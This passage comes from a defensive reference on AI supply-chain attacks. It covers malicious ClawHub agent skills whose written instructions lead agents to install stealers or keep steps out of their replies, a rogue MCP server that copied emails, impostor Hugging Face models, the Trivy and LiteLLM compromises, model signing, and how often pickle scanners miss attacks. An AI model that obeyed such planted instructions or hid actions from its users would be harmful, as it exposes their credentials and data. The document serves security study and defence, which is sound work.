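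Users can easily let in outside content by accident. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched third-party content, as did 9% of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. Someone who installed ten ClawHub skills at random would have an 86% chance of getting at least one that fetched such content. Researchers have studied combinations of skills less than single skills. *SkillProbe* (2026) notes that two of the largest skill studies explicitly excluded attacks that chain several skills together.

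### The email copied by postmark-mcp

In September 2025, Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. An impostor had copied Postmark's code and published it on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, where Postmark had never published its server. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to the impostor's address.

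The model could not have detected this, because each email reached its intended recipient and the tool reported success. A scan for hostile tool descriptions would also have missed the change, which was in the code. Comparing the new version with the previous one would have revealed it immediately, and a team that had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have run the extra line.

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that 20% of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The release dates make this estimate doubtful. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so all 15 clean versions came out within about two days. That is hardly enough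 time for the package to become the trusted part of daily work that Koi describes. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* puts total downloads at 1,643, and automated systems that copy every new npm release probably made many of those.

The publisher deleted the package after Koi asked about it, but that didn't stop copies already installed. OSV listed the package on 26 September as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which is a malicious-package entry, not a CVE. Anyone who used the package had to uninstall it, search their email logs for the publisher's address and replace any password they had sent by email.

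### The ClawHub campaigns

In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on the ClawHub marketplace. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from one account. Koi used an OpenClaw agent to audit the marketplace, and one of its researchers validated every finding. Koi published the findings on 1 February and named the main campaign ClawHavoc.

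The skills in this campaign claimed to track cryptocurrency wallets, summarise videos or keep other software up to date. Their documentation looked professional, but the "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program that users had to install first. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal. It installed Atomic macOS Stealer, rented malware that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

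The skill packages contained only text and links, with the malware hosted on other sites. The attack could work if either a person or an agent followed the instructions. After the attack was publicised, Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available on 5 February. They had 14,285 downloads in total, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

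### Why the counts differ

Several companies counted malicious skills on ClawHub and got very different numbers. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* reports a later count by the security company Acronis, and Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* gives the exact figure.

| Source | Date | Count | What it includes |
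|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 335 | Skills from the ClawHavoc campaign, among 2,857 on ClawHub; 341 malicious skills in all |
| Antiy | 5 February 2026 | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical archive, including removed ones |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February 2026 | 1,467 of 3,984 | Skills with any security issue; 76 confirmed malicious |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | 824 | Malicious skills among more than 10,700 |
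| Acronis, via Cyber Security News | 2026 | 575 | Malicious skills from 13 accounts |

Antiy and Acronis identify the same two accounts as the main culprits but disagree on how much those accounts published. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu and 390 to sakaen736jih, while Acronis attributes 334 and 199 skills to them. Antiy's figures are about twice as high. This would make sense if the archive held two versions of most skills and Antiy counted each version, but Antiy doesn't state whether it did. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each skill once, however many versions it had.

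The 76 is incomplete because the researchers didn't have time to check every skill their scanner had flagged. The 1,467 includes well-intentioned skills that handle passwords carelessly or read web pages, so it isn't a count of malicious skills. Yet the headline of Snyk's blog post calls the 1,467 "malicious payloads", and The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) credits Snyk with classifying about 900 skills as malicious, 20% of the total.

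*SKILLLITE* (2026) gives a similar percentage, citing a March statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Koi counted 824 malicious skills among 10,700, which is less than 8%. The 20% figure seems to come from dividing the number of malicious skills in mid-February by the size of ClawHub two weeks earlier.

### How common are malicious skills elsewhere?

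Three studies in 2026 scanned large collections of skills and then checked by hand what their software had flagged.

| Study | Skills scanned | Flagged skills reviewed | Confirmed malicious | Share of reviewed | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 762 | 157 | 21% | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 620 | 400 | 65% | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | about 134,000 | 359 | 131 | 36% | 0.10% |

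Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough check, in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected skills from two registries in January 2026 and found 4,287 with suspicious patterns. They ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, the count behind the base rate at the start of this reference. The registries later removed all 157.

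The true number of malicious skills could be much higher. Liu and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 93% of this sample contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the 60-second test. Dormant triggers are not necessarily malicious, but if even one in ten were, the total would rise from 157 to more than 500. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

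*MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries and combined rules with a language model. Etteib and colleagues looked mainly for hostile instructions, so their count leaves out many attacks that rely on code. They report 83% precision, but 131 of 359 is 36%. Including the tools they found for attacking other systems raises the count to 211, or 59%. The registries overlap, so the three totals can't simply be added.

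All three rates are far below the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub on 1 February. The difference is mostly due to a few prolific accounts. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. A count of skills therefore depends heavily on whether one of these accounts was active at the time, and is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

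Vulnerable skills are much more common than malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from December 2025, and *SkillProbe* reports that 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability. The study may have missed some malicious skills because marketplaces had already removed them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 listings in July and August 2026 to study what ordinary skills can do. It deliberately left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used, so its sample can't be used to estimate how many skills in a whole marketplace are dangerous.

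### How marketplaces screen skills

ClawHub first responded by adding a button for reporting skills. According to Antiy, the site automatically hides any skill that at least three different users report. ClawHub then added scanning by VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal also has a language model read the whole skill, including its scripts, and summarise what it does (VirusTotal, 2026). The marketplace skills.sh uses scanners from the companies Gen, Socket and Snyk, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026).

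Users have to interpret the results carefully. In April 2026, skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) showed a medium-risk warning for a skill called clawhub because the skill downloaded and ran the latest version of a package each time. This is a real risk because the package could change, but it isn't evidence that the author meant harm.

Screening has not kept malicious skills out. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that claimed to have security checks. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, with these results for six of them:

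| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with a language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

Based on these figures, Sentry and VirusTotal must have disagreed on at least 77% of the malicious skills and 23% of the benign ones. Neither would be adequate alone. In a marketplace of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, Sentry would catch about 157 but also flag more than 23,000 harmless skills. VirusTotal would raise only about 100 false alarms but miss 125 malicious skills.

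A scanner's score also depends on the test. VirusTotal's recall was 66 percentage points higher on the skills collected from ClawHub than on the full benchmark, and most of the ClawHub skills used the same fake prerequisite. Snyk reports that its most serious alerts caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills, but it found those skills by checking what its own scanner had flagged. A single language model wrote about four-fifths of the benchmark's malicious skills, which is a weakness of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues list VirusTotal as a multi-engine scan, so its low score may not reflect the newer language-model summaries.

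### Why code scanners miss prose

Liu and colleagues identified 632 problems in their 157 malicious skills, with 84% in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% in executable code. A scanner built for code looks for particular functions, commands or known malware. An instruction such as "keep this step out of your reply" contains none of these, and the operating system never executes it. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Cisco's rules caught 47% of the attacks placed in code but only 19% of those written as instructions.

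Searching for suspicious phrases helps, but an attacker can reword them. Etteib and colleagues compared a keyword search with a small language model that ranked passages by how strongly it attended to them. The keyword search ranked the hostile passage in its top ten for 86% of malicious skills, and the model did so for 95%. Their test contained only 21 malicious skills, so the difference is two skills.

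The same instruction can be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. For example, a request for an access key is reasonable in a deployment skill but suspicious in a weather skill. A scanner therefore has to compare a skill's requests with its stated purpose, which is why scanners that use a language model did better in the benchmark. However, these scanners also flagged many legitimate skills that install helpers or run commands.

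Some attacks are split between a skill's written instructions and its code. The instructions might tell the agent to save a settings file, and a script then loads that file and runs a command from it. A code scanner and a filter for hostile instructions can both miss this, because the script and the setup step each look ordinary on their own. Guo and colleagues tried scanners made for software packages and filters made for hostile prompts, and found that combining them didn't solve the problem. Some flagged almost everything, in one case 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills.

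Marketplaces can make mass uploads harder without analysing any text. If ClawHub had limited new publishers to ten skills a day, the publisher who uploaded 354 from one account on 31 January would have needed more than a month to upload them, or 35 more accounts, each at least a week old.

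## False names, hijacked packages and signatures

Limits on new accounts don't stop an attacker who publishes under a name people already trust, as the postmark-mcp impostor did with Postmark's. Triage therefore has to check a component's identity as well as its content. Checking identity means establishing whether the component comes from the publisher its name suggests and whether anyone has changed it since. Both checks are needed because a copy with a misleading name can be harmless and a genuine release can be hostile.

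Attackers have four common ways to pass off a component as something else. All of them can defeat a check that relies on the component's name or number of users.

| Method | What the attacker does | Why a name check fails | Why a popularity check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Publishes under a name that resembles a known one | A hurried reader takes it for the original | Software can generate downloads and likes |
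| Reuse of an abandoned account name | Registers a name that its owner gave up | The name is identical | Old code and tutorials keep sending users there |
| Stolen publishing credentials | Releases a new version through the real project | The name and account are genuine | The project earned its popularity with earlier versions |
| Dependency confusion | Puts a package on a public index under a name that a project uses on its own index | The installer finds exactly the name it requested | The installer doesn't consider popularity |

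PyTorch suffered a dependency confusion attack in December 2022. Its nightly builds (daily test versions) needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. Somebody published a different package with that name on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and the installer gave PyPI's package priority. People who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got code that stole data including their SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other machines. PyTorch renamed its package and reserved the new name on PyPI. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists the case among several attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow.

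### A copy with 244,000 downloads

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal details in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). By 7 May, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes it as a copy with a nearly identical model card, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The instructions differed only in telling users to run a script.

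The script first produced fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check on the files. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, which led to a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack worked only on Windows and failed silently on other systems. The attacker could replace the command on the text-sharing site at any time without changing the repository or its hash.

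The copy had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, though its evidence mostly concerns the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names made up of either a first name, surname and number or an adjective, noun and number. Some of these accounts also followed another publisher, anthfu, which led HiddenLayer to six more repositories with almost the same malicious script.

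A download count is a weak reason to trust a model, because a program can easily request the same file thousands of times. The account name was a better clue in this case, since the genuine model was at openai/privacy-filter. Software could also look for new accounts whose model cards duplicate those of well-known models. Many legitimate quantized copies would match too, so the rule would need a second condition, such as the presence of instructions to run a script.

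### Old names with new owners

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a title. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then create a model under the old title, and programs that requested the model by name would download the replacement.

If a model disappeared along with its account, programs that needed it stopped working and somebody would probably investigate. A takeover was harder to notice if the owner had first moved the model to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirected requests to the new location, so nobody needed to update the name in their code. Once an attacker registered the old account name and put a model there, the redirect stopped and the same request returned the attacker's model.

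Unit 42 searched the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, for models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered an abandoned account name from each catalogue, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell and deployed it through the service. Both times they gained access to the machine serving the model. Vertex showed a green tick next to the model they took over, which meant only that Google had verified that the model could run there. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects whose code requested names that anyone could claim.

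Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks models whose authors have disappeared. According to Hugging Face (2026), a newer Microsoft catalogue, announced at Build 2026, stores the weights in Azure before deployment. Deploying a model from it shouldn't depend on who owns the name at the time, but Microsoft refreshes the catalogue weekly, so it would still have to check that the account hasn't changed hands.

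### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

An attacker with stolen publishing credentials doesn't need to imitate anyone. According to PyPI's analysis, the intruders in the December 2024 Ultralytics attack used the project's automated release process and later its PyPI access token. A larger campaign in March 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities that many projects run automatically whenever they build a new version.

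Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by the company that maintains Trivy, gives this sequence:

1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole a privileged access token.
2. On 1 March, the maintainers disclosed the theft and replaced their credentials, but they missed some.
3. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to alter two add-ons that run it in GitHub's build service.
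4. On 22 March, after the maintainers had removed those files, the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions.

Projects usually choose a GitHub add-on by its tag, a label such as a version number that points to one state of the code. Anyone who can write to the repository can normally move a tag. The attackers moved 76 of the main add-on's 77 version tags, so a project that had requested the same version for years now ran the attackers' code. Their script stole credentials from the build machine's files and memory, then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. It sent the credentials to an address that misspelled Aqua Security's name.

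The attackers copied the author, date and description of each original change. GitHub had signed many of the originals, but the replacements had no signatures, and some were dated 2021 although they built on code from March 2026. GitHub still displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags, and Aqua Security warns users not to rely on it. Aqua's post gives two different reasons why one tag wasn't moved. Either GitHub's immutable-release feature protected it, or the attackers left it alone because it already pointed to the code they were using as a base, so it is unclear whether the feature protected anything.

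LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library for language models, ran the security scanner Trivy in its build process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three causes of the incident that followed. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a fixed version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy needed access to LiteLLM's code but not to those credentials. The company is now moving its security scans and its release step into separate environments.

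On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs stresses that this was the real project, not a lookalike. Both versions contained code that searched for cloud keys, SSH keys and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The second version also installed a `.pth` file, which Python reads whenever it starts, so the code could run even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so comparing it with the published package would have exposed the attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it used pinned dependencies.

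LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which fits the number of downloads better. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute. At that rate, people would install all versions together no more than 80,000 times in 40 minutes, but PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone.

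Most of the known damage came from Trivy. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* reports that the security company SOCRadar identified 2,188 affected organisations, 95% of which had lost data before the LiteLLM versions appeared. That leaves about 110 that LiteLLM could have been the first to expose, although SOCRadar could count only the organisations it could identify. The attackers also reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, on 27 March. Microsoft (2026) lists two more compromised projects: another security scanner, Checkmarx KICS, and, by late April, a command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden.

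### How model signing works

A hash on a model's download page doesn't protect users if an attacker can replace both the model and the hash. A digital signature solves this by linking the hash to a publisher's identity. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that can sign models of any format or size. It works with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a public service that spares publishers from keeping a secret key. With Sigstore, the process has six steps:

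1. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the model's folder and puts the results in a list.
2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly created key. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes.
3. The publisher's software signs the list with the key, which it won't need again.
4. It sends the signature and certificate to a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones. The log returns a proof that it has recorded the entry.
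5. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof along with the model.
6. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again and compares them with the signed list. It also checks the signature, the proof and the publisher's identity.

The log lets a publisher discover signatures that others made in its name, though it can't prevent them. It also helps users confirm that they received the same version as everyone else, rather than one made specially for them.

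A signature has to cover every file in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* points out that many deployments sign only the weights, so an attacker can still change the templates and configuration. Signing and verifying the whole release blocks the paper's attack.

Speed is rarely a problem when signing models or checking their signatures. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 GB repository of Llama 3.1 8B in 1.5 seconds. The 2.3 TB repository of the 405-billion-parameter version took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent on hashing. Checking a signature takes about six milliseconds once the user's software has hashed the files.

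### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular identity signed exactly these files, but not that the files are harmless. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes further and describes a verified model as "exactly what was intended by its creators", which is true only if the creators intended to publish that model.

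In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, they took a temporary publishing token from a build machine's memory and released the packages under the project's own identity. The packages had valid provenance records at level 3 of SLSA, a set of standards for secure software builds. Such a record confirms which build process produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended", according to the security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral AI attack reports that the same campaign reached Mistral's Python library.

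Less than six weeks earlier, PyPI had recommended temporary publishing tokens in its report on LiteLLM. These are still safer than permanent tokens, which an attacker can keep for months, but they don't help if the attacker is already on the build machine and uses one immediately.

Impostors can sign their files too. The Open-OSS account could have published a valid signature in its own name, and software that checked only that a signature was present would have accepted the fake Privacy Filter. The user's software has to be set in advance to require a signature from OpenAI.

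Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the hub could vouch for publishers' identities, since publishers already have to log in to upload a model. But if the identity were just the account name, anyone who registered an abandoned name could also sign as its former owner. The hub could avoid this by retiring old names or by identifying each account with a number that it never reuses.

### Who signs and who checks

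Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that users currently have to take a publisher's claims about a model on trust. They cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, any of which could have let an attacker upload models in someone else's name. They want hubs to make signing the default, verify each signature on upload and display the result.

They also address the objections that signing adds too much overhead, that the tools are too immature and that other problems are more urgent. Their timings rebut the first objection, and if hubs do the work, it doesn't have to be built into every loader. Urgency is harder to judge. A signature would have done little for someone who didn't know which account published Privacy Filter, but it could have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions. The attackers bypassed the official release process, so they couldn't have produced a signature that only this process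 could make. LiteLLM has since begun to sign its Docker images.

Few publishers have signed their models. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing method, which requires publishers to manage their own keys. PyPI dropped a similar feature because hardly anyone used it and nobody could verify many of the signatures. At an industry meeting in September 2024, a participant said that confirming a downloaded model's author was still an open problem (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025).

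The tools have improved since then, but users also have to run them. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue with the OpenSSF format. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), verification is still a manual step when a server downloads a model. Red Hat distributes an add-on that can verify signatures automatically for workloads an administrator has labelled. Without automatic checks, a missing or invalid signature may go unnoticed.

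Attackers may also try to steal signing keys. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI decided to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications and asked users to update by 12 June, although it had found no evidence that anyone had altered its software (OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026)). Sigstore's temporary keys reduce this risk, but an attacker can still target the publisher's login or build machine.

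### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Signatures on original weights don't cover the quantized copies that many people run. The person who makes a copy can sign it, but the signature only proves who published it, and someone dishonest could sign a backdoored copy. To link the copy to the original, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion reliably. GGUF has no field for the build environment, and no model card described it in full. Only 19 cards listed the release of llama.cpp that the publisher used.

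The researchers then tried to recreate files from four repositories of Qwen models that disclosed more than most. The information on the model cards wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in the popular Q4_K_M format. After adding two missing details, the researchers reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on ordinary x86 processors. One was the precision used for each part of the model, which mattered for models with a hybrid structure. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This tiny rounding difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights and therefore the stored file.

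A single compiler setting produced identical files on all the tested platforms, with perplexity only 0.06% higher. The result of zero out of 198 is therefore due more to poor records than to a technical obstacle. But even with good records, repeating the conversion wouldn't expose the quantization backdoor that Egashira and colleagues built, because it is already in the original weights.

### Pinning and the cost of missed fixes

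Pinning means telling an installer or loader to fetch one exact version of a component. A hash is the safest way to specify that version, because attackers can move version tags, as they did in the Trivy attack. PyPI recommends lock files, which record a hash for each package, and notes that `pip freeze` records only names and versions. For Hugging Face models, Unit 42 recommends specifying a commit, a saved state of the repository that has its own hash. If an attacker took over the account name, the loader would stop with an error because the new repository wouldn't contain that commit.

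Many users don't pin versions, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest one. But a pinned version can still be malicious. A developer who created a lock file while the malicious LiteLLM release was available could have recorded its hash and kept requesting that release until PyPI removed the file.

The main drawback of pinning is that users don't receive security fixes automatically. A team that stayed pinned to the old version of Transformers until the CVE for its configuration flaw appeared would have gone without the fix for 81 days.

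A cooldown is a compromise in which the installer ignores versions published within the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both the malicious LiteLLM and the malicious telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A team that updated regularly would also have received the Transformers fix after three days instead of 81. Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. Before the Transformers CVE appeared, they could have done so only if another notice had identified the release as a security fix.

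Cooldowns work only if somebody detects the attack before they end. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, and it might have received fewer if everyone had waited three days to install it. Researchers who scan new packages would still find some attacks, but malicious code that stayed inactive for a week could get past both the scans and the cooldown.

The right choice for the shop depends on the component. It can pin its base model and adapter for a long time and miss few security fixes, because publishers rarely issue them for weights. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy in private storage, which would let the shop's server start even if the publisher deleted the original. Loader packages need regular updates, so the shop should use a lock file and review it every week, with a three-day cooldown for routine releases and none for announced security fixes. It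 should apply the same rules to its security scanner and run the scanner on a machine with no credentials for publishing software or reaching the customer database.

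## How scanners detect malicious components and how often they err

A file with a valid signature can still be harmful, so organizations also need to examine what they download. Most scanners for model files look for code in pickle files, which are becoming rarer but haven't disappeared. In March 2025, *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026.

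### Five ways to examine one file

Suppose the shop wants an image model that recognises damaged goods in customers' photos, and the only suitable one is a PyTorch archive with a pickle inside. The pickle repeatedly calls a standard function to rebuild the weights. It also calls `getattr`, which looks up part of a Python object by name, to find a method of the model's detection layer. This is normal for YOLO, a popular family of image models. An attacker publishes a copy with one extra call, which runs a shell command that sends the user's SSH key to a server. A good scanner should pass the original and block the copy.

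A blocklist scanner compares the functions that a pickle imports with a list of dangerous ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan work mainly this way. They flag the copy because the function that runs shell commands is on their lists. They would probably also flag the original because it imports `getattr`, which an attacker can use to reach other functions. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan also has a list of safe functions. If a function is on neither list, the user has to decide whether it is safe.

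An allowlist accepts only functions that somebody has judged safe. Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, has an allowlist for machine-learning files. According to the company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the list excludes any function that could run code, import other objects, read or change attributes, or start another deserialization. Fickling therefore stops the copy even if the attacker uses a dangerous function that nobody has thought to ban. It also rejects the original, because the original uses `getattr`, which reads attributes.

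PickleBall creates a separate allowlist for each library by analyzing the library's source code, starting from the model's class, to find which types and functions Python needs to rebuild such a model. For a recent YOLO library, the resulting policy let a pickle import 1,816 names but call only 61 of them. PickleBall replaces any other import with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model tries to use it, so a harmless model can still load even if its file contains a leftover training record.

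A trained classifier learns from examples to distinguish malicious pickles from safe ones. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) gives its classifier only the share of a pickle's instructions that belongs to each type, such as REDUCE. The classifier never receives function names, so it is hard to fool by renaming functions. However, it may have trouble detecting a single malicious call added to a large model, because the call adds about five instructions to what can be thousands and hardly changes the shares.

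The classifier's results also depended heavily on the data. On files from the researchers' own collection, the best version caught 87.5% of malicious files and passed 96.9% of safe ones. On files collected by Kellas and colleagues, it caught 93% of malicious files but passed only 61% of safe ones. Ohayon and colleagues report a higher F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than PickleBall's on those files, 81% against 76%. But with 82 malicious and 255 safe files, the 93% and 61% rates give an F1 score of about 59%.

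DITTO examines how a pickle uses each function. It follows the pickle's instructions but records any risky call instead of making it. It then discards the routine steps and uses a language model to check whether the rest are normal for rebuilding a model. In one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two. For the shop's files, DITTO would show the language model that `getattr` fetches a method of the detection layer, which is harmless, and that the extra call runs a shell command.

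Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. It caught every malicious file and flagged an average of seven benign ones, or 0.7%. Without the step that discards routine instructions, it flagged 50 benign files. In the same test, PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read but flagged 28.7% of the benign ones.

Runtime tracing runs the file on an isolated machine and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a program or use the network. DynaHug records these calls while a model loads and flags any model whose calls differ from those of normal models for the same task. ModelShield looks for sequences of calls that amount to an attack. If they worked as intended, both would accept the original, and ModelShield would catch the copy when it sent the key.

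### How ModelShield traces a system call to a model

Loading one PyTorch model can produce thousands of system calls, most of which come from PyTorch itself, the graphics software and other libraries. The tracer that Casey and colleagues built in 2024 looked for a few suspicious calls without working out what had caused them. According to Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. Their own tool, ModelShield, connects each call to the model operation behind it:

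1. ModelShield identifies the file's format and prepares an input, in this case a random image. It needs one because some payloads act only when somebody uses the model.
2. It puts wrappers around the functions that load and run models. When PyTorch starts to load the file, the wrapper writes a tag into a table that the operating system's kernel can read. The tag identifies the operation, its phase (loading or inference) and the thread (the strand of the program) that is carrying it out.
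3. A small monitor inside the kernel records each system call. It looks up the thread that made the call and adds the tag to the record.
4. If that thread starts another thread or program, the monitor gives the new one a linked tag. A shell that the payload opens therefore remains connected to the model.
5. ModelShield compares the tagged calls with 195 patterns of attack, keeping loading and inference separate.

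A pattern matches only if its steps are connected. To match the pattern for SSH key theft, a model must open the key file, read it, connect to an outside address and send data over that same connection. The amount sent must roughly match the amount read, allowing for encoding. Without these conditions, the scanner could mistake a model that reads a network settings file and then downloads its weights for one that steals data.

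ModelShield also found the fake Qwen2 model. Its tags linked the loading of the model to a connection to the attacker's server three processes later.

The opposite approach is to list what normal models do. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, which lists the expected actions for each framework and phase and flags everything else. RE-MOAT doesn't need a description of the attack, but an analyst has to extend the list when a framework starts to do something new.

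### A test on 336 files

Ali and Case compared seven tools on the 252 benign and 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues assembled. One of them, ModelAudit, is another scanner that examines files without running them.

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 62.2% | 100% |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 25.0% | 100% |
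| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 47.4% | 97.6% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% | 56.0% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

DynaHug had perfect recall only because it flagged every file. Its developers had trained it on text-generation models, and the test included many other kinds of models. All 16 false alarms from PickleScan and ModelScan were caused by harmless models that used `getattr` or another blocklisted function.

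Kellas and colleagues found that 44 of PickleBall's 51 rejections were YOLO models whose files referred to a class by a shortened name, such as `models.common.Conv` instead of `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. The policy contained only the full name. Better name matching might therefore remove most of these false alarms, but it would have to avoid admitting an attacker's module with the same short name.

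The malicious half of the test favours tools that recognise known attacks. Of its 84 files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where earlier scanners had detected them, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past existing scanners. Files on Hugging Face that no scanner had detected couldn't be included, so the recall figures are probably too high for new attacks.

### Is a file that only prints text malicious?

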